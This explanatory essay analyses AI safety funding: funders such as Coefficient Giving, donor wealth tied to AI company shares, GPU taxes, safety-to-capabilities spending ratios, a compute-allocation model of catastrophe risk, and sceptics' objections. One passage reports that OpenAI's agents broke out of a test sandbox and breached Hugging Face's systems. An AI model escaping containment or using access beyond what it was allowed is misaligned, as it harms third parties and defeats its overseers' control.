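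A dominant funder's mistakes also become the field's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. A smaller, independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was making some grants in that area before Coefficient Giving caught up. Few people could notice such gaps. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking.

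For these reasons, Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, the least valuable ones Good Ventures still funds. But Coefficient Giving is seeking co-funders, and offers its advice to anyone giving at least $250,000 a year, so it benefits from a high estimate. The estimate also dates from October 2025, before the large increase in Coefficient Giving's own grants, and may since have risen or fallen. Donors who follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations can fund work that is a poor political fit for Good Ventures, but they will probably share Coefficient Giving's blind spots, which only donors with their own advisers can correct.

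### New donors with the same shares

The largest new source of money is likely to be the founders and staff of AI companies, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of the foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, according to The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Paying out 10% a year would produce $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gives a similar figure of about $40 billion, which depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic going public, as Anthropic has since done.

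These sums are for all kinds of philanthropy, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, has hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead work on preventing disease. Still, if 3% of $37 billion went to AI safety, it would roughly match Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026.

This money would add donors without spreading the risk, because their wealth would rise and fall together. Chen asks how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. An 80% fall would cut Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion a year to about $7 billion. That could still pay for more safety work than donors fund today, but organisations that had hired staff expecting the higher figure would be in trouble. Chen gives no figures for Moskovitz's and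 Tallinn's holdings, so their exposure to AI is only a suspicion.

The source of safety funding can also create a conflict of interest. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which depends on philanthropy. The Next Web points out that if such groups come to rely on donated AI shares, their budgets will depend on the value of the companies they examine. A donor with no stake in AI would therefore be more valuable to them than another Anthropic employee giving the same amount.

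A tax on GPUs could fund safety research without relying on donors. Jones argues that AI companies have too little reason to pay for reducing the risk they create because other people bear much of it, and asks whether governments should introduce such a tax. The revenue would fall in a crash too, but only as companies bought fewer chips, so safety funding would rise and fall with the spending it is supposed to balance.

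## Whether a low ratio shows that more money would help

New money for safety, whether from a tax on GPUs or from Anthropic's staff, reduces the danger only if researchers can do something useful with it. The ratio is poor evidence of whether they can, because it compares two spending totals and doesn't measure what either achieved. People who doubt that a small share shows a large need have several reasons, and they do not all dispute the same point in the advocates' argument.

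### Chips and salaries

Much of the gap arises because capital expenditure buys equipment and buildings, while safety grants have mostly paid people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers and pays each of them $500,000 a year. It also spends $4.95 billion on computing for the capability team and $50 million on computing for the safety team. Safety then costs 2% as much as capabilities, although just as many people work on it. There was never a reason to expect the two sums to be equal, just as an airline has no reason to expect its inspectors to cost as much as its aircraft.

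That rules out parity as a target, but it does not show that safety teams have enough resources. They may spend little partly because they are refused the chips they ask for. OpenAI's leaders, for example, reportedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for GPUs.

Safety research also uses more compute than it once did. Coefficient Giving says important technical research requires larger compute budgets, and it now encourages its grantees to plan for them. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will try to do rigorous alignment research on a larger scale. The announcement does not break down that sum between chips and salaries.

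A company can use the same chips for safety or capabilities work. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to the registration statement that Gan quotes. A lab that wants more safety research can therefore reassign chips it already has instead of building a new data centre. This means the objection about people and capital applies more to some ratios than to others. Dividing grants by capital expenditure mostly compares salaries with construction. Anthropic's 6% compares chips with chips, so the difference between people and capital cannot explain why it is low, although safety work may still need fewer chips than training does.

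### What the next dollar buys

Suppose capabilities spending is $400 billion and safety spending is $400 million, a ratio of 0.1%. The next year, capabilities spending doubles and safety spending stays level, so the ratio halves to 0.05%. A donor is considering giving $1 million to a team that tests whether AI models hide their intentions. The team would hire the same people and run the same experiments as it would have a year earlier, so the donation may buy as much as it would have then.

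The donor cares about the marginal return, the good done by the next dollar. That return can fall while the ratio stays the same. If safety and capabilities spending both doubled, the ratio would still be 0.1%, but the best safety projects might already be funded, and the next million dollars would go to weaker ones.

Whether a low ratio shows that more money would help depends on whether the amount of safety work needed grows with capabilities spending, and that probably varies with the type of work. A reliable method for detecting deception might work on a model of any size, in which case building more data centres would not create a need for more such methods. But companies have to repeat testing for each new model, and the work of monitoring AI agents grows with the number of agents. The answer also depends on how companies spend the extra capabilities money. Using more chips to answer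 customers' questions creates more chances for misuse, but does not by itself produce a more powerful model.

If higher capabilities spending brings dangerous systems sooner, a safety project that can finish within a year becomes more valuable, and a five-year doctoral programme may become less so. Better models can also make safety researchers more productive, so an extra dollar of safety funding could achieve more even as the ratio falls. A falling ratio therefore gives donors good reason to reassess what safety projects can achieve, but it doesn't by itself show that more money would help.

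### A model in which the share matters

Gan's model of a single lab assumes that how fast safety researchers learn depends on safety's share of the lab's compute, not on the amount. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share gives safety researchers twice as much compute after that time, but they learn no faster.

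The assumption makes sense if each generation of models takes proportionally more compute to study. It is too pessimistic if lessons from small models carry over to large ones. Gan also assumes that half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because the lab picks it up by, for example, studying the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns:

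pace of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

By this formula, the pace is 1 when safety has 5% of compute, about 1.21 when it has 10%, and 1.5 when it has 20%. Each additional percentage point therefore adds less as the share grows, from about 5% of the original pace when safety has 5% of compute to about 3% when it has 15%.

By the same formula, if the lab's compute doubled while the amount used for safety stayed the same, safety's share would fall to 2.5% and the pace of learning would fall by about 15%, to 0.85. (Gan's simulations never let the share go below 5%, so this applies the formula slightly outside the range they covered.) If learning depended instead on the amount of compute used for safety, it would not slow at all. So even on the assumption most favourable to people who cite the ratio, progress falls by much less than the ratio does.

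Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts. If the lab keeps its starting split throughout, the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, is 75%. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8%, using only compute that would have served customers, lowers that to 58%. The chance falls to 51% if the lab instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Spending early helps more because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes later. Under either plan, customers lose services worth about two months of what they would normally have received over the period.

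These percentages depend on assumed risks. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, another figure from that example. This input matters most for the funding argument because it amounts to assuming that safety research works well, so the model cannot be evidence that it does. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI passes the top experts. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant split that costs customers the same leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

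The model is more useful for showing who gives up the compute, which can't be seen from the ratio alone. If a lab moves ten percentage points of its compute from customers to safety, its ratio of safety to capability research rises from 5:50 to 15:50. If it takes the ten points from capability research, the ratio becomes 15:40. The second change raises the ratio more, but customers lose something then too, because they get better models later. They also wait longer for the compute that capability research would have released when it finished.

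Gan finds that a lab loses less by taking compute from customers if they can use that released compute immediately, and that it should also take compute from capability research if they cannot. If research uses more than about 64% of the lab's compute, it should give some up regardless of what customers can use. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its research might exceed that share, because paying customers received at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes from those figures that the compute should come from slowing capability work. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research alone may be below the threshold.

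All of this is advice for a company or its regulator. A philanthropist cannot reassign a lab's chips. A grant can rent compute for outside researchers, but the model does not include them.

### Too few people to spend the money

A donor who accepts that more safety work would be valuable might still find nobody to pay to do it. Coefficient Giving says that lack of staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

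Founders are in short supply as well. Large funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. The gaps include technology for verifying international AI treaties, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and software that would stop thieves from copying a model. To fill one of these gaps, a grantmaker has to define the project, find someone who could lead it and persuade them to do it, which takes far more time per dollar than judging an application. Coefficient Giving's recruiters expect a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. They say that when they hire one fewer person, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but the organisation has repeatedly hired fewer people than it planned to.

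If that is right, an extra dollar given to Coefficient Giving may achieve very little this year, whether the ratio is 0.1% or 10%. The same dollar could do more if it went to a donor who can choose projects independently. Good organisations can be short of money simply because they are waiting for Coefficient Giving to review them or want other backers.

Funders also differ a lot in how much they give per employee. According to a table of the field's donors kept by Manifund, a charity that makes small grants and hosts other people's, Coefficient Giving expects to give about $13 million per full-time employee in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $6 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with a staff of one. It makes some of its grants through Manifund, so others share the work, but such large differences suggest that the limit depends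 partly on how a funder chooses to operate.

The best reply to the objection is that absorptive capacity, the amount of new money a field can use well, can grow. A grantmaker can move ten times as much money in a month by working on a $50 million grant instead of a $5 million one. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million, approved 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has also started Project Tailwind, a programme to find people who might set up ambitious new safety organisations.

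The reply is stronger because organisations need months or years to hire and plan, so money they receive now can prepare them for larger sums later. Those sums may arrive soon. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy quoted in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, wants the field to broaden its funding and its approach before that money arrives. Trying more kinds of work can also help the field draw on a wider range of people.

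Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled in a year, so the field can evidently accept much more money than it used to. It is harder to tell whether the field uses the money well, and nobody will be able to judge Resolution for years. Bigger grants and shorter vetting save grantmakers' time, but they also make each mistake more expensive. Higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving also supports, add to the field when they attract someone from a capabilities team, but mostly raise costs when they attract someone from another safety group. The shortage of people is therefore a good argument for spending first on recruitment, training and new grantmakers, which also requires money.

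### Sceptics who think the field is already rich

The critics so far could agree that AI might be extremely dangerous. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, does not think the field is poor or its fears are well founded. She tracks the organisations that warn of extinction and their donors, and traces much of the money to a small group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Fortune (2025) reported that by her count these donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. By October 2026 her tally had reached $2.879 billion.

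That total combines money already given with money that she projects, so it is not comparable with any annual figure for safety spending. The $2.879 billion is about 0.7% of the $410 billion that four companies spent on capital in 2025, and even that overstates safety's share, because it compares several years of giving with one year of capital spending. The entries in Manifund's table add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with a little double counting.

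Weiss-Blatt could accept nearly every ratio that advocates quote, because her disagreement is about the size of the risk. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (April 2026), she criticised a documentary for giving equal standing to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe. She called Yudkowsky "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic", which is true but does not answer his arguments. If the risk is close to zero, a billion dollars of safety spending is too much at any ratio, but if it is even 1%, a calculation like Jones's can justify far more than anyone has given.

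Other sceptics appeal to expert opinion. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) reposts a report that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That is compatible with the surveys in which AI researchers give a median of 5% or 10%, since someone can think a disaster is possible but unlikely and distant. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a much higher median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. But many of them chose this work because they were worried, so their median is weak evidence for anyone else.

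A better argument that the field is rich compares its spending with that of other advocates, not with spending on data centres. A billion dollars builds only a small part of a large data centre, but it pays for a great many think-tank fellows. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, argues that a well-funded network shaped the research agenda, public debate and political decisions, and gives California's AI safety bill SB 1047 as its best example. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on getting elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This money was partly meant to buy influence, and it can be a large sum for that purpose even if the safety-to-capabilities ratio is very low.

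It is less clear how much influence the money bought. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. But her own newsletter's headline about one study, according to its listing on Reletter, was that doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilise the public. The donors may have swayed officials without moving voters, but then the public's distrust must have come from somewhere else.

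In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. AlgorithmWatch compares the firms with tobacco companies in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, but thinks they more likely noticed how well the extinction story worked than planned it in secret. It suspects that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

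Ahmed is right that the warnings are unproven. The risks in Jones's and Gan's models are assumed inputs, and no experiment has settled them. The motive Ahmed suspects is also plausible. Audits and licences carry fixed costs that a trillion-dollar company can absorb and a start-up may not, and the same large companies decide what counts as safety when they publish figures about themselves. But a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be correct, and Russell and Bengio, who have given the same warning, are academics with no large AI company to protect. Ahmed's suspicion is a reason to favour safety research that AI firms neither pay for nor direct, which somebody else would have to fund.
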